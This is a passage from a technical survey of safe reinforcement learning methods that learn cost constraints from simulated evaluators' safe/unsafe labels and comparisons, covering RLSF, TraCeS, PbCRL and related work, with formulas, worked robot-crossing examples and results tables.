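In these multi-step methods, the researchers choose the floor or the welfare function. Siddique and colleagues observe that work on fair reinforcement learning generally assumes that fairness preferences are known in advance, and they take their own welfare function as given too. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) learns several policies with different trade-offs and lets the people affected choose, because they can rarely say beforehand how much performance they would give up for fairness, but they still choose among notions of fairness that somebody else has defined.

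Few methods, if any, appear to learn the fairness constraint itself from auditors' reports about many-step decisions. An auditor can compare two loan applicants on the same afternoon, but the harm to group B shows up a year later and can't be seen by comparing any single pair of people. To object, the auditor would have to know what would have happened under another policy. Even then, the learner would have to work out which of thousands of loans had caused the harm.

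Liu, Kline and Wei's algorithm learns from votes on whether a trajectory is harmless enough, and in principle it could use votes on whether a trajectory is fair enough. But its theorem requires the judged quantity to be a sum over steps. A welfare function that sorts the groups' totals at the end doesn't meet this requirement unless the designer can rewrite it as such a sum.

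## Simulated evaluators who label behaviour safe or unsafe

In SABRE, the algorithm that learned minimum gaps, the evaluator labels single actions. A delivery robot that acts ten times a second takes 600 actions in a one-minute crossing, so giving the whole crossing one label saves the evaluator a lot of work. But if the crossing was unsafe because the robot cut behind a child, perhaps five of the 600 actions were responsible, and the label doesn't show which ones, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem.

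A "safe" label is more informative than an "unsafe" one. If the evaluator labels a crossing safe only when it contains no unsafe actions, that one label means all 600 actions were safe.

In most experiments on this problem, a script labels behaviour using the simulator's true cost function, which the agent never observes. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) does this so that labelling errors aren't confused with faults in the algorithm.

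### From segment labels to a cost function

Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback, or RLSF, is a method that Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) present in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*. The designer knows the reward and the budget but not the cost. Each action in each state is either safe, with a cost of 0, or unsafe, with a cost of 1. (For brevity, "state" here includes the action taken in it.)

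The evaluator watches a whole trajectory and then labels it segment by segment. A segment can be a single step or the entire trajectory, and it counts as unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. Chirra and colleagues chose these labels because they expected people to give them more consistently than overall impressions or counts of unsafe moments.

Let $p_t$ be the learner's estimate of the probability that the state at step $t$ is safe. A segment is safe only if every state in it is, so its probability of being safe is

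$$P = \prod_t p_t .$$

Choosing the estimates that make the evaluator's labels most probable doesn't work with long segments. Before training, the learner might give each of 500 states a 50% chance of being safe, which makes $P$ about $3 \times 10^{-151}$. The learner then already predicts an "unsafe" label with near certainty, so receiving one leaves it almost nothing to correct. If training has instead pushed all the estimates close to 1, $P$ is also close to 1, and a single "unsafe" label produces an enormous correction. Chirra and colleagues measured the corrections and found that they quickly vanished or exploded.

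RLSF therefore changes the formula for unsafe segments. It replaces the probability that at least one state is unsafe, $1-\prod_t p_t$, with the probability that all of them are, $\prod_t (1-p_t)$. Taken literally this is false, since a crossing with one close pass doesn't consist of 600 close passes. But the new loss splits into a separate term for each state:

$$L = -\sum_{\text{safe segments}} \sum_t \log p_t \;-\; \sum_{\text{unsafe segments}} \sum_t \log(1-p_t).$$

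Each state gets its segment's label, which gives the learner an ordinary classification problem with some wrong labels. The probability that all the states are unsafe is never higher than the probability that at least one is, so the new loss is never smaller than the original, and making the new loss small makes the original small too.

Let $d_g$ be how often a state occurs in segments labelled safe, and $d_b$ how often it occurs in segments labelled unsafe. The estimate that minimises the loss is the share of safe labels:

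$$p^* = \frac{d_g}{d_g + d_b}.$$

RLSF gives the state a cost of 1 if $p^*$ is below one half and 0 otherwise. In practice, a neural network estimates $p^*$ so that unlabelled states get an estimate too.

### Why safe states can look dangerous

Suppose the robot passes a bench in five labelled segments. Nothing bad happens at the bench, but in three of the segments the robot later cuts someone off. The bench therefore gets two safe labels and three unsafe ones, and the learner maximises $2\log p + 3\log(1-p)$. The maximum is at $p = 0.4$, which is below one half, so RLSF gives the bench a cost of 1. With a budget of 0.05, the robot may pass the bench on at most one crossing in twenty.

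If the evaluator never misses a violation, an unsafe state can't be misjudged as safe. Every segment that contains it gets an "unsafe" label, so $d_g = 0$, its score is 0 and its cost is correctly 1. Chirra and colleagues prove that the learned cost of any policy then exceeds its true cost by exactly the discounted number of times the policy visits safe states that have more unsafe labels than safe ones. A policy that stays within the budget on the learned cost therefore also stays within it on the true cost.

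The number of safe states RLSF misjudges depends on the length of the segments and how badly the agent behaves. If each of the other steps in a segment has an independent 1% chance of a violation, a safe state scores above one half in segments of up to 69 steps and below one half in longer ones. For a reckless agent, this limit would be much lower.

If the evaluator never misses a violation, one safe label proves that a state is safe, and the learner could treat the bench as safe. In slides also titled *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Reddy, Varakantham and Paruchuri (Reddy is listed as Chirra on the paper) assume that every safe state gets a safe label at least once. That isn't enough when the cut-off is one half, because the bench has two safe labels and still counts as unsafe. A lower cut-off would remove many such errors, but the higher one allows for some mistakes by the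 evaluator.

The cut-off can correct for only some missed violations. Suppose an unsafe state occurs in five segments and the evaluator overlooks the violation in three of them. The state scores 0.6 and gets a cost of 0, so the robot can visit it any number of times without using its budget. If a state has been labelled only once, a single oversight has the same effect. The proof requires that unsafe states never receive safe labels, so its guarantee no longer holds once the evaluator misses a violation, even if the cut-off corrects for the mistake.

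The proof also requires that every state has been labelled. For a state with no labels, the formula gives 0 divided by 0, so the network extrapolates and can be wrong in either direction. A robot that has only crossed in dry weather might treat wet cobbles as safe.

### Which trajectories to show, and how the policy changes

RLSF alternates between collecting feedback and training. In each round, the agent runs its current policy, the evaluator labels some of the trajectories, and the network learns from all the labels collected so far. The agent then uses the known rewards and learned costs to update its policy with PPO-Lagrangian, which combines a standard learning algorithm with a Lagrange multiplier.

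RLSF saves the evaluator's time by showing only trajectories that contain at least a set number of new states. It assigns each state a short binary code, which similar states tend to share, and counts a state as new if no labelled trajectory has contained its code. Chirra and colleagues found that the network was less accurate on new trajectories than on familiar ones, which supports asking about the new ones. As the agent's behaviour settles, fewer trajectories qualify, so the number of questions falls without a preset schedule.

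They compared the novelty rule with choosing trajectories at random or by how uncertain the network was about them, each with either a constant or a falling number of queries per round. The novelty rule gave the best results and used about 1,950 queries on average, while the other methods had a budget of 2,000, but each result averages only three training runs.

Because the agent collects its own data, it can also remain too cautious. If the learned cost of a state is too low, the agent goes there, the evaluator labels the behaviour unsafe, and the estimate improves. But if the cost is too high, the agent stays away and never gets the labels that would correct it. When Chirra and colleagues kept only the most recent 100,000 steps of feedback, or about two rounds, the agent became overly conservative, and they offer this lack of corrective labels as one explanation. Forgetting older feedback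 probably also contributed.

### What RLSF achieved with a scripted evaluator

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on 11 simulated benchmark tasks. Seven had a budget of zero, and for these they measured the share of steps with a violation. The other four, the Goal and Push tasks, allowed a positive budget and required the agent to reach a target or push a block to it while avoiding obstacles. The researchers compared RLSF with PPO-Lagrangian given the true cost function. This comparison is demanding because they report the average of six runs for RLSF but only the best run for PPO-Lagrangian.

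| Task | Labels collected | Return, known cost | Return, RLSF | Violations or cost, known cost | Violations or cost, RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 890 | 45.26 | 36.42 | 0.4% of steps | 1.9% of steps |
| Car Circle | 1,063 | 14.34 | 9.37 | 0.84% | 0.54% |
| Walker2d | 4,170 | 2,947 | 2,783 | 0.16% | 0.05% |
| Point Goal | about 7.9 million | 26.16 | 24.65 | 34.19 (budget 40) | 35.08 |
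| Point Push | about 6.4 million | 6.00 | 2.68 | 26.08 (budget 35) | 30.51 |

In 7 of the 11 tasks, RLSF reached roughly 80% or more of the return achieved with a known cost function. It also performed much better than a method that imitates good trajectories and avoids bad ones, even though that method received feedback on every trajectory the agent produced. On Point Goal, the imitation method's return was 10.86, and its average cost of 52.76 exceeded the budget.

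Only part of this success came from whole-trajectory feedback. In the first three tasks in the table, the evaluator gave one label per episode of 500 or 1,000 steps. The Goal and Push tasks needed a label for every state, as did three simulated highway scenarios called Driver. In the Driver scenarios, RLSF was about as safe as the known-cost agent. For Point Goal, the evaluator saw 7,892 trajectories of 1,000 steps each, which would take a person about 2,200 hours to label at one second per state.

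In Goal and Push, the agent touches small obstacles only briefly, so a label on a long segment gives almost no clue about which moment was unsafe. In Driver, an untrained agent drives so badly that every long segment would be unsafe, and no state would get a safe label. State-level labels already identify the unsafe states, so the 24.65 on Point Goal isn't evidence that RLSF can solve the credit assignment problem. When Chirra and colleagues tried longer segments on that task, the overestimate grew and performance dropped significantly.

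They also plotted the learned costs against the true ones. On Point Goal, with a label for every state, they matched closely once there was enough data. On Point Circle, with one label per trajectory, the learned cost was slightly too high. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) got a return of only 5.78 from RLSF on a Goal task where a known cost gave 23.50. They suspect that RLSF overestimated the cost there too.

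One remedy is to raise the budget to offset the inflated cost. On Car Circle, where the problem was worse, this increased the return, and larger budgets increased it more. The guarantee holds only if the budget rises by no more than the overestimate. The cost function was learned because nobody could write it down, so the designer doesn't know the size of the overestimate and would have to guess how much to raise the budget.

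A cost learned from one agent can be used to train another. Chirra and colleagues learned costs from the simple Point robot, leaving out readings of its own speed and acceleration, and used them to train Doggo, a four-legged robot, without any new feedback. On the Circle task, Doggo's return was about a quarter lower with the transferred cost than with the true one (2.00 against 2.69), but its violation rate was also lower (0.18% against 0.63%). On Goal, its return was about a sixth lower (1.20 against 1.45), and its average cost was also lower (37.31 against 40.86).

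### When the budget is unknown too

RLSF's labels mean that something unsafe happened, so the designer still has to decide how much unsafe behaviour to allow. People may find it more natural to judge the behaviour as a whole. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) gives the example of a car that leaves its lane. This may be fine at low speed to avoid a pothole, but not at high speed on a clear road. A person could say whether a drive was acceptable without being able to say how much each second outside the lane should count or what total to allow.

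TraCeS, which first appeared in 2025, learns from such verdicts. It assumes that once a drive becomes unacceptable, it stays unacceptable. The evaluator can judge the complete trajectory or add verdicts at checkpoints. If the drive was acceptable up to step 20 and unacceptable by step 40, it crossed the limit at some point from step 21 to step 40.

A neural network reads the trajectory step by step and predicts, after each one, the probability that the drive is still acceptable. The credit for a step is the new probability divided by the previous one. In an example with invented numbers:

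| Step | Still acceptable | Credit | Cost ($-\log$ credit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Step 3 halves the probability, so it gets most of the blame. The credits multiply to the final probability, 0.46, and the network learns by matching that product to the evaluator's label. Steps that also occur in many acceptable drives tend to keep a credit close to 1, even when the drive is unacceptable. The bench in the RLSF example would therefore probably not be blamed.

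RLSF avoids this kind of product because it shrinks towards zero over long segments. Low and colleagues keep the calculation stable by summing logarithms and not letting any of them fall below $-7$. Their network also carries a summary of everything that has happened so far, because a close pass that would be tolerable early on may be the one that exceeds the limit later.

The designer chooses the share of trajectories that should be acceptable instead of setting a budget. Low and colleagues use 90%. If residents accept a crossing only when it has no close pass, the predicted share of crossings with a close pass may then be at most one in ten. An ordinary multiplier method uses the negative logarithms of the credits as costs. If their total averages at most $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.105, the average predicted probability of an acceptable trajectory is at least 0.9, by Jensen's inequality. The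 requirement is only as reliable as the predictions, and Low and colleagues' approximation result assumes that the predictions are accurate for the current policy.

To keep the credits accurate, TraCeS retrains the network as the policy changes. The network also outputs an uncertainty for each credit, and the evaluator labels only trajectories with high relative uncertainty. Labelling every trajectory made no significant difference to the results.

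The 2025 version of the paper describes tests on 12 tasks. A script labelled a trajectory unacceptable once its true cost exceeded a budget of 25. RLSF was given this budget, but TraCeS was given neither the budget nor the true cost. Both methods started from networks pre-trained on an existing dataset. The figures below are averages over eight training runs.

| Task | Known cost and budget: return (cost) | RLSF: return (cost) | RLSF: labelled trajectories | TraCeS: return (cost) | TraCeS: labelled trajectories |
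|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 46.6 (21.5) | 41.9 (1.6) | 3,244 | 43.2 (16.2) | 5,830 |
| CarCircle1 | 18.3 (23.5) | 14.3 (33.8) | 7,479 | 17.4 (11.3) | 4,005 |
| Ant | 3,313 (14.4) | 2,221 (5.8) | 9,036 | 2,885 (19.5) | 4,657 |
| Walker2d | 2,682 (10.3) | 2,798 (0.3) | 15,227 | 2,211 (24.1) | 5,735 |

On PointCircle1, RLSF used less than a tenth of its budget, as one would expect from a method that overstates cost. But on CarCircle1, its average cost was well over 25 and varied enormously between runs. The guarantee that errors only make the method more cautious assumes exact label counts for every state, and it evidently doesn't always hold for a neural network trained with an imperfect algorithm.

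TraCeS had an average cost below 25 on all 12 tasks. It earned more reward than RLSF on six of the eight tasks where both ran, and needed fewer labelled trajectories on six of the eight. The average costs don't show what share of trajectories stayed below 25, which is closer to what TraCeS is meant to control.

A simpler design, which learned a cost for each step and a single budget, did worse. It predicted "acceptable" when the estimated costs added up to less than the estimated budget. On the Hopper task, its policy had an average true cost of 284, more than eleven times the limit.

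Low and colleagues also found that blame is usually highest in the five steps right after the true total passes 25 and low in stretches where nothing costly happens, with smaller peaks at some earlier violations. An engineer could therefore use the credits to find the moment a drive became unacceptable, but they would be a less reliable guide to how the earlier violations added up. Low and colleagues say that the credits are a substitute training signal and don't recover the hidden costs.

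### A stop label and earlier mistakes

Both methods query the evaluator again during training. That isn't possible if the designer has only a fixed archive of old runs, some of which a supervisor stopped. Each stopped run then has only one mark, at the first violation, although the mistake that caused it may have come several seconds earlier.

Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, spread that mark over the preceding steps. A network predicts from each partial run how likely it is to end in a stop, and each step's cost is the change in that prediction. If the predictions over the four steps of a stopped run are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, the costs are 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2. The method then adds the missing 0.1 to the last step so that the costs total 1.

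Gelo and colleagues prove that this leaves the set of permitted policies unchanged, because every run still has the same total cost. The proof holds however poor the network's predictions are, and would hold even if the method assigned all the cost to the first step of each run. It therefore doesn't show that the method assigns cost to the right actions. They acknowledge that the method detects statistical associations, not causes. If most of the robot's accidents happen after it enters the square by the north gate, the method will assign a high cost to entering by that gate.

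With 5,000 recorded runs each of simulated highway driving and a robot arm, the method reduced violations about fivefold and had no statistically significant effect on reward. For each method, Gelo and colleagues trained policies at five budgets and evaluated the policy with the fewest violations. A designer who has only the recorded runs would find it harder to choose that policy.

They also tested wrong labels on the highway task. They moved the stop by up to 15 steps in either direction and, in a separate test, gave 20% of runs the opposite label. Violations rose less under the new method than under two simpler ones. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) reports a similar test, in which performance declined gradually as more simulated safety labels were flipped.

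Random mistakes do less harm than consistent ones. If an evaluator gets 20% of single-state labels wrong at random, an unsafe state scores about 0.2 under RLSF's formula and still counts as unsafe. A consistent blind spot is as harmful here as it was for LoBiSaRL and ACOL, because if the evaluator never notices cyclists, a close pass to one would score as high as any harmless move.

### Choosing what kind of feedback to ask for

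Identifying which action was at fault is easier if the evaluator can correct the robot's path, but a correction takes more effort than a label. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, by Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), describes a robot that decides where it needs feedback and which kind to request. The robot is meant to learn about side effects that the designer left out of the reward, such as breaking a vase on the way to a goal.

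The robot can ask for approval of an action, a correction, a ranking of two actions or a demonstration. For approvals and corrections, it can also ask how severe the side effect was. In one of the tests it uses recordings of where people looked. It then goes through four steps until it has used up its allowance for questions:

1. It groups similar states, for instance those on grass and those on concrete.
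2. It picks more states from groups where the latest feedback contradicted its earlier predictions. If three groups have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and it can ask about 20 states, it picks 12, 6 and 2.
3. It chooses a form of feedback and asks about all those states.
4. It retrains a classifier that predicts no side effect, a mild one or a severe one, with penalties of 0, 5 and 10.

In the third step, it picks the form $f$ with the highest value of

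$$\frac{\psi(f)}{V_f\, C(f)} + \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_f + \epsilon}} .$$

$\psi(f)$ is the probability that the person will answer in that form, $C(f)$ is the effort it takes, $t$ is the current round number, $n_f$ is how many times the person has already answered in that form, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. $V_f$, which Anand and Saisubramanian call the information gain, measures the mismatch that remains between the feedback and the retrained classifier, so dividing by it favours forms that the classifier has learned well from.

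Suppose that in round 10, requests for approval have a 90% chance of being answered, an effort of 1 and a mismatch of 0.5, and the robot has received approvals six times. Requests for corrections have a 60% chance of being answered, an effort of 3 and a mismatch of 0.1, and the robot has received corrections three times. Approvals score $1.80 + 0.62 = 2.42$ and corrections score $2.00 + 0.88 = 2.88$, so the robot asks for corrections even though they take more effort.

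Even with the more informative forms of feedback, the robot still has to guess which actions were unacceptable. After a correction, it treats every action except the one the person chose as unacceptable. After a ranking, it marks the losing action as unacceptable even if both were harmless, and the winning one as acceptable even if both were harmful. Unlike RLSF with a perfect evaluator, the robot can therefore mislabel both acceptable and unacceptable actions.

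Anand and Saisubramanian tested the method in four simulations: a city with grass and puddles, a room with vases, a box-pushing task and the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The method's side-effect penalties were similar to or lower than those of the alternatives, which included always asking for the cheapest form, always asking for the one most likely to get an answer, and picking states at random. This table gives the average cost of completing the task, where lower is better:

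| Simulation | Agent that ignores side effects | Adaptive querying | Agent told all side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 36.1 | 49.2 | 51.4 |
| Vases | 36.0 | 63.0 | 54.5 |
| Box pushing | 39.8 | 46.2 | 44.6 |
| Freeway | 61,661 | 1,727 | 3,760 |

Anand and Saisubramanian conclude that their method avoids side effects without substantially affecting the task. This conclusion is fair for box pushing, where wrapping the box prevents the damage. But in the room with vases, their method's task cost was 75% higher than that of the agent that ignored side effects, and also higher than that of the agent that knew all the side effects. In Freeway, avoiding side effects helps with the task, because a chicken that gets hit is sent back.

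They also trained robots on only one or two forms of feedback. Corrections alone prevented side effects with the least feedback. Approvals needed many more answers but worked considerably better when combined with corrections. When demonstrations and corrections were used in sequence, it was better to start with demonstrations in box pushing but with corrections in the room with vases. A designer could hardly have known this beforehand, which is the best argument for letting the robot choose the form of feedback as it goes along.

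The learning problem was fairly easy, however. In the city, the classifier's only inputs were the surface type and whether there was a puddle, the two features that determine the damage. The method also uses fixed learned penalties rather than a constraint.

A program simulating a person supplied all the feedback except the gaze recordings and demonstrations for Freeway. It chose at random among safe actions, with a preference for efficient ones, so it could be inefficient but not wrong about safety. The robot also knew in advance how likely the simulated person was to give each form of feedback and how much effort each took, and these figures never changed. A real operator who got tired of making corrections partway through a session would answer less often and less carefully, but the robot would keep choosing questions using the original figures.

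## Simulated evaluators who compare behaviours

An evaluator who can't say whether a crossing was safe enough may still be able to say which of two crossings was safer. Comparisons alone can't set a cost budget. Adding safe/unsafe labels shows where the limit lies, but doesn't ensure that the learned costs have the right average, which is what a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) limits. A learned cost function can rank every trajectory correctly and put each one on the right side of the limit, and still get the average badly wrong.

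### The right order with the wrong average

Suppose the delivery robot's cost is 1 for every step it spends within half a metre of someone, and its budget is an average cost of 5 per crossing. It had little trouble on three recorded crossings but got stuck in a crowd on the fourth.

| Crossing | True cost | Learned from comparisons | Learned from comparisons and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
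| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 30 | 4 | 6 |
| Average | 9 | 2.5 | 3 |

The true average cost is far over budget. The costs learned from comparisons are in the same order as the true costs but average 2.5, so the robot seems to have used only half its budget of 5. If the evaluator also labels the fourth crossing unsafe, that crossing's learned cost must rise above 5. Raising it to 6 is enough, but the average is then only 3, still under budget.

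In principle, the evaluator's choices could reveal how much worse the fourth crossing was. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an evaluator picks the safer clip 99.3% of the time when the cost difference is 5, and practically always when it is 27. Telling those differences apart would take a great many comparisons, and the choices of an evaluator who never makes a mistake reveal only the order of the costs.

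Li and colleagues argue that safety costs are especially prone to this error because one violation often leads to others. A robot that has just hit an obstacle is likely to be close to more of them, so a few trajectories have very high costs and raise the average. Cost functions learned with the Bradley-Terry formula tended to produce a more symmetric distribution of costs, without these extreme values.

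### A margin for unsafe trajectories

To correct the underestimate, Li and colleagues designed Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning, or PbCRL. The simulated evaluator labels which of two trajectories has the lower cost and whether each one is within the budget. The learner never receives the budget as a number. It minimises the sum of three losses to fit a total cost $\hat C(\tau)$ for each trajectory $\tau$, on a scale where the budget is at zero.

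The comparison loss is the usual one. With $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, it is, averaged over pairs,

$$L_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat C(\tau_{\text{worse}}) - \hat C(\tau_{\text{better}})\big).$$

The safety loss treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary trajectory that lies exactly on the limit. A margin $\delta$, which Li and colleagues call the dead zone, applies only to unsafe trajectories:

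$$L_{\text{safe}} = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma\big(-\hat C(\tau)\big) & \text{if } \tau \text{ is safe,} \\ -\log \sigma\big(\hat C(\tau) - \delta\big) & \text{if } \tau \text{ is unsafe.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose an unsafe trajectory has a learned cost of 0.5, which is already on the correct side of zero. The loss pushes this cost up with a strength of 0.38 without a margin and 0.62 with a margin of 1, so the cost ends up higher with the margin after the same amount of training.

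The third loss rewards the learner for spreading its costs out:

$$L_{\text{SNR}} = -\zeta\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat C)}{\mathcal H}.$$

SNR stands for signal-to-noise ratio, $\zeta$ is a small weight, and $\mathcal H$ is the entropy of the comparison labels, intended to measure their uncertainty. If every trajectory has nearly the same learned cost, the agent gets little guidance on how to lower its cost. Li and colleagues show that a larger variance raises an upper limit on how strongly the cost can change the policy, though this doesn't guarantee a larger change. The entropy may have little effect, because if the two clips appear in random order, about half the labels favour the first clip, and the entropy stays near 0.69 however clear the judgements are.

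Training has two stages. The learner first fits its costs to an archive of 18,000 answers with a fixed margin. While the agent trains with a Lagrange multiplier, the evaluator answers another 2,000 questions about the agent's own behaviour. The learner uses them to refit the costs and adjust the margin, by reducing

$$L_\delta = \big(\hat P_{\text{vio}} - P_{\text{vio}}\big)^2,$$

where $\hat P_{\text{vio}}$ is the share of new trajectories that the learned cost places over the limit and $P_{\text{vio}}$ is the share that the evaluator calls unsafe. If the learned cost flags 10 trajectories in 100 and the evaluator flags 20, the learned cost understates the danger and the margin should grow.

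This check compares how often trajectories are unsafe, not how unsafe they are. In the four-crossings example, the costs learned from comparisons and labels correctly put one crossing in four over the limit. The recalibration would therefore change nothing, even though the learned average cost is a third of the true one.

### What the theorem on heavier tails proves

Li and colleagues prove that, at every step of training, an unsafe trajectory has a higher learned cost with the margin than without it. The proof compares two learners that start from the same estimate and use the same step size $\eta$. Without the margin, each step changes the estimate by

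$$\hat C \leftarrow \hat C + \eta\big(1 - \sigma(\hat C)\big),$$

and with it by

$$\hat C \leftarrow \hat C + \eta\big(1 - \sigma(\hat C - \delta)\big).$$

When the two estimates are equal, the increase is larger with the margin. For any step size below 4, a higher estimate stays higher after an update, so the estimate learned without the margin never catches up. Li and colleagues conclude that the margin gives the distribution of costs a heavier right tail, meaning that costs are more likely to exceed any given positive value.

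That is a weaker property than being heavy-tailed in the usual statistical sense, where extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. The same update rules show that the margin never raises an estimate by as much as $\delta$. Subtracting $\delta$ from the estimate with the margin gives a value that follows the same rule as the estimate without the margin but starts lower, so it stays lower. With a margin of 1, the estimate therefore rises by less than 1, whether a trajectory's true cost is 30 or barely exceeds the budget. The margin raises the estimates for unsafe trajectories as a group, but the safety labels don't indicate how far apart those estimates should be.

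The proof covers only the safety loss and assumes that training can change each trajectory's cost independently. In practice, a neural network assigns all the costs, and the comparison and variance losses also affect them. The theorem also doesn't show that the learned average cost approaches the true one, which it will undershoot if the margin is too small and overshoot if the margin is too large. Li and colleagues also prove that, under standard assumptions, PbCRL as a whole converges to a locally optimal policy for the learned constraint, which may differ from the real constraint.

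### Results beside the budget

Li and colleagues tested PbCRL on six simulated robot tasks. In HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Humanoid, a robot has to run fast without exceeding a speed limit. In Goal, Push and Button, a small robot has to reach a target, move a box or press the right button without touching obstacles. A script with access to the true costs answered all the questions. The method listed as "Plain Bradley-Terry" in the table also receives comparisons and safety labels but has no margin. Its design comes from Safe RLHF, a method for language models. Each entry gives the return, with the true cost in brackets, averaged over five runs.

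| Task | Budget | Known cost | PbCRL | Plain Bradley-Terry | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 2,619 (4.8) | 2,367 (4.7) | 2,494 (5.6) | 2,084 (3.3) |
| Walker2d | 5 | 3,057 (4.9) | 2,659 (4.6) | 2,807 (4.9) | 2,415 (3.7) |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,876 (5.0) | 5,247 (4.9) | 5,948 (5.9) | 4,816 (4.1) |
| Goal | 20 | 23.5 (20.7) | 23.4 (18.5) | 24.3 (27.0) | 5.8 (8.2) |
| Push | 35 | 4.8 (36.2) | 3.2 (34.9) | 4.1 (41.9) | 1.1 (20.1) |
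| Button | 40 | 9.0 (38.3) | 8.7 (37.5) | 9.0 (50.8) | −2.0 (4.3) |

PbCRL's average cost was below the budget on all six tasks. Plain Bradley-Terry exceeded the budget on five, by 35% on Goal and 27% on Button. On Walker2d it stayed within the budget and earned more than PbCRL, so the underestimate isn't always large enough to matter. PbCRL's averages were also close to the budget. On Push, its average cost was only 0.14 below the budget and varied by about 3, so some runs presumably exceeded it.

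The plain method underestimated costs on both Goal and Button. On Goal, its final policy had a learned cost of 0.12, almost at the limit of zero, but its true cost was 27.0, against a budget of 20. On Button, the learned cost was 0.51 below the limit, but the true cost was nearly 11 above the budget. An engineer who saw only the learned cost would have approved the Button policy. Checking classification accuracy wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because on Button the plain method classified 82% of trajectories correctly, compared with 80% for PbCRL.

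Li and colleagues gave all six tasks a cost budget of 20. The plain method exceeded it on every task, while PbCRL exceeded it on two, with average costs of 20.3 and 20.7.

How cautious PbCRL is depends on the margin set before training. On Goal, the final cost was 28.1 with no margin, 27.5 with a margin of 0.1, 18.5 with 1 and 16.5 with 2. A designer who doesn't know the true costs can't run this comparison, so guessing the margin partly replaces guessing the budget. The online answers help with that guess. When the learner used only the archive, the cost was over budget on both Goal (22.7) and Push (37.5).

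The weight on the variance term also has to be chosen carefully. With a weight of 0.001, the return on Goal was 23.4, compared with 20.7 without the term, and the final costs were almost the same. With a weight of 0.01, the return dropped to 6.5.

The behaviour in the archive came from an agent trained with the true cost function. A designer who has to learn the cost function wouldn't have such an agent, and recordings of a more reckless one might contain few trajectories near the limit. Human evaluators would also need about 170 hours to answer 20,000 questions at half a minute each.

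### Why RLSF did so much better in its own paper

RLSF learns from labels on segments and tends to overestimate cost. In tests by Chirra and colleagues, it had a return of 24.65 on the Goal task and used most of its cost budget. In the tests of PbCRL, RLSF had a return of 5.8 on the same task.

One difference between the papers is the budget, which was 40 in the RLSF paper and 20 in the later one, but this can explain only a little of the difference in results. An agent given the true cost earned 26.2 with a budget of 40 and 23.5 with a budget of 20, although the first figure is from its best run and the second is an average. On Push, where both papers used a budget of 35, RLSF earned 45% of the known-cost agent's return in its own paper and 22% in the later one, so something other than the budget must have changed.

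The main difference is probably the feedback. Chirra and colleagues collected labels on single states for Goal and Push. Li and colleagues limited every method to 20,000 queries and describe RLSF's feedback on these tasks as trajectory-level. On Goal, the budget is 20, and an agent that uses all of it touches obstacles in about 20 of 1,000 steps. If one bad step is enough for the whole trajectory to be labelled unsafe, the other 980 steps are labelled unsafe too, and RLSF learns that nearly everything is dangerous.

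The learned costs fit this explanation. On Goal, RLSF's final policy had a true cost of 8.2 but a learned cost of 89.5, more than four times the budget. On Push and Button, the learned costs were about 80 and 78. The agent never came close to meeting the constraint on learned cost, so the multiplier would have kept rising and the reward would have counted for less.

On the three running tasks, RLSF still achieved about 80% of the known-cost return. Two of these tasks, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, were also in the RLSF paper, where one label per trajectory worked as well. The later results are therefore consistent with the earlier ones, and they show that PbCRL makes better use than RLSF of 20,000 answers about whole trajectories in the obstacle tasks, for which the RLSF paper used labels for single states.

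### When the evaluator makes mistakes

Li and colleagues acknowledge that PbCRL assumes feedback without noise or inconsistencies. They tested the effect of noisy feedback by flipping some of the preference labels at random, then measuring how far the learned distribution of costs was from the true one. They used the Wasserstein distance, which is smaller when less shifting is needed to turn one distribution into the other.

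| Labels flipped on Goal | PbCRL | Plain Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.8 | 42.7 |
| 5% | 24.5 | 53.4 |
| 10% | 36.8 | 60.1 |
| 30% | 82.8 | 79.6 |

PbCRL kept its advantage with up to 10% of labels flipped but lost it at 30%. The test doesn't include the resulting returns or costs, and this distance is an imperfect substitute. For example, in a simulated driving task with a blocked road, PbCRL and the plain method had almost the same distance without noise (5.9 and 6.0), but only PbCRL stayed within the budget.

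Random flips also don't reflect which comparisons people find difficult. A real reviewer will make more mistakes when comparing two similar crossings than when comparing a smooth crossing with a collision. Mistakes on similar crossings may do less harm, because the crossings have similar costs.

### Evaluators who want different things

The script in the PbCRL experiments compared trajectories by their safety cost alone, but people who compare two clips may also favour the faster crossing or the route they would have taken. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, study a crowd whose members have different goals but share a dislike of danger. Nobody asks them about safety separately. The designer wants to extract this shared dislike and use it on a new task whose reward ignores safety.

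They assume that an evaluator of type $z$ scores each action as

$$r(s,a,z) = r_{\text{user}}(s,a,z) + r_{\text{share}}(s,a),$$

where $r_{\text{user}}$ is personal taste and $r_{\text{share}}$ is $-K$ for an unsafe action and 0 otherwise. The simplest way to use the crowd's answers is to pool them and fit one reward function, as if they all came from the same person.

Lin and Brown's proofs rely on a 2024 result by Siththaranjan and others that, with unlimited data, such a pooled reward ranks trajectories by Borda count. A trajectory's Borda count is the number of alternatives it beats, averaged over the evaluators. Suppose that 80% of evaluators prefer the robot to keep to the north side of the square and 20% prefer the south side, but all of them care more about avoiding close passes.

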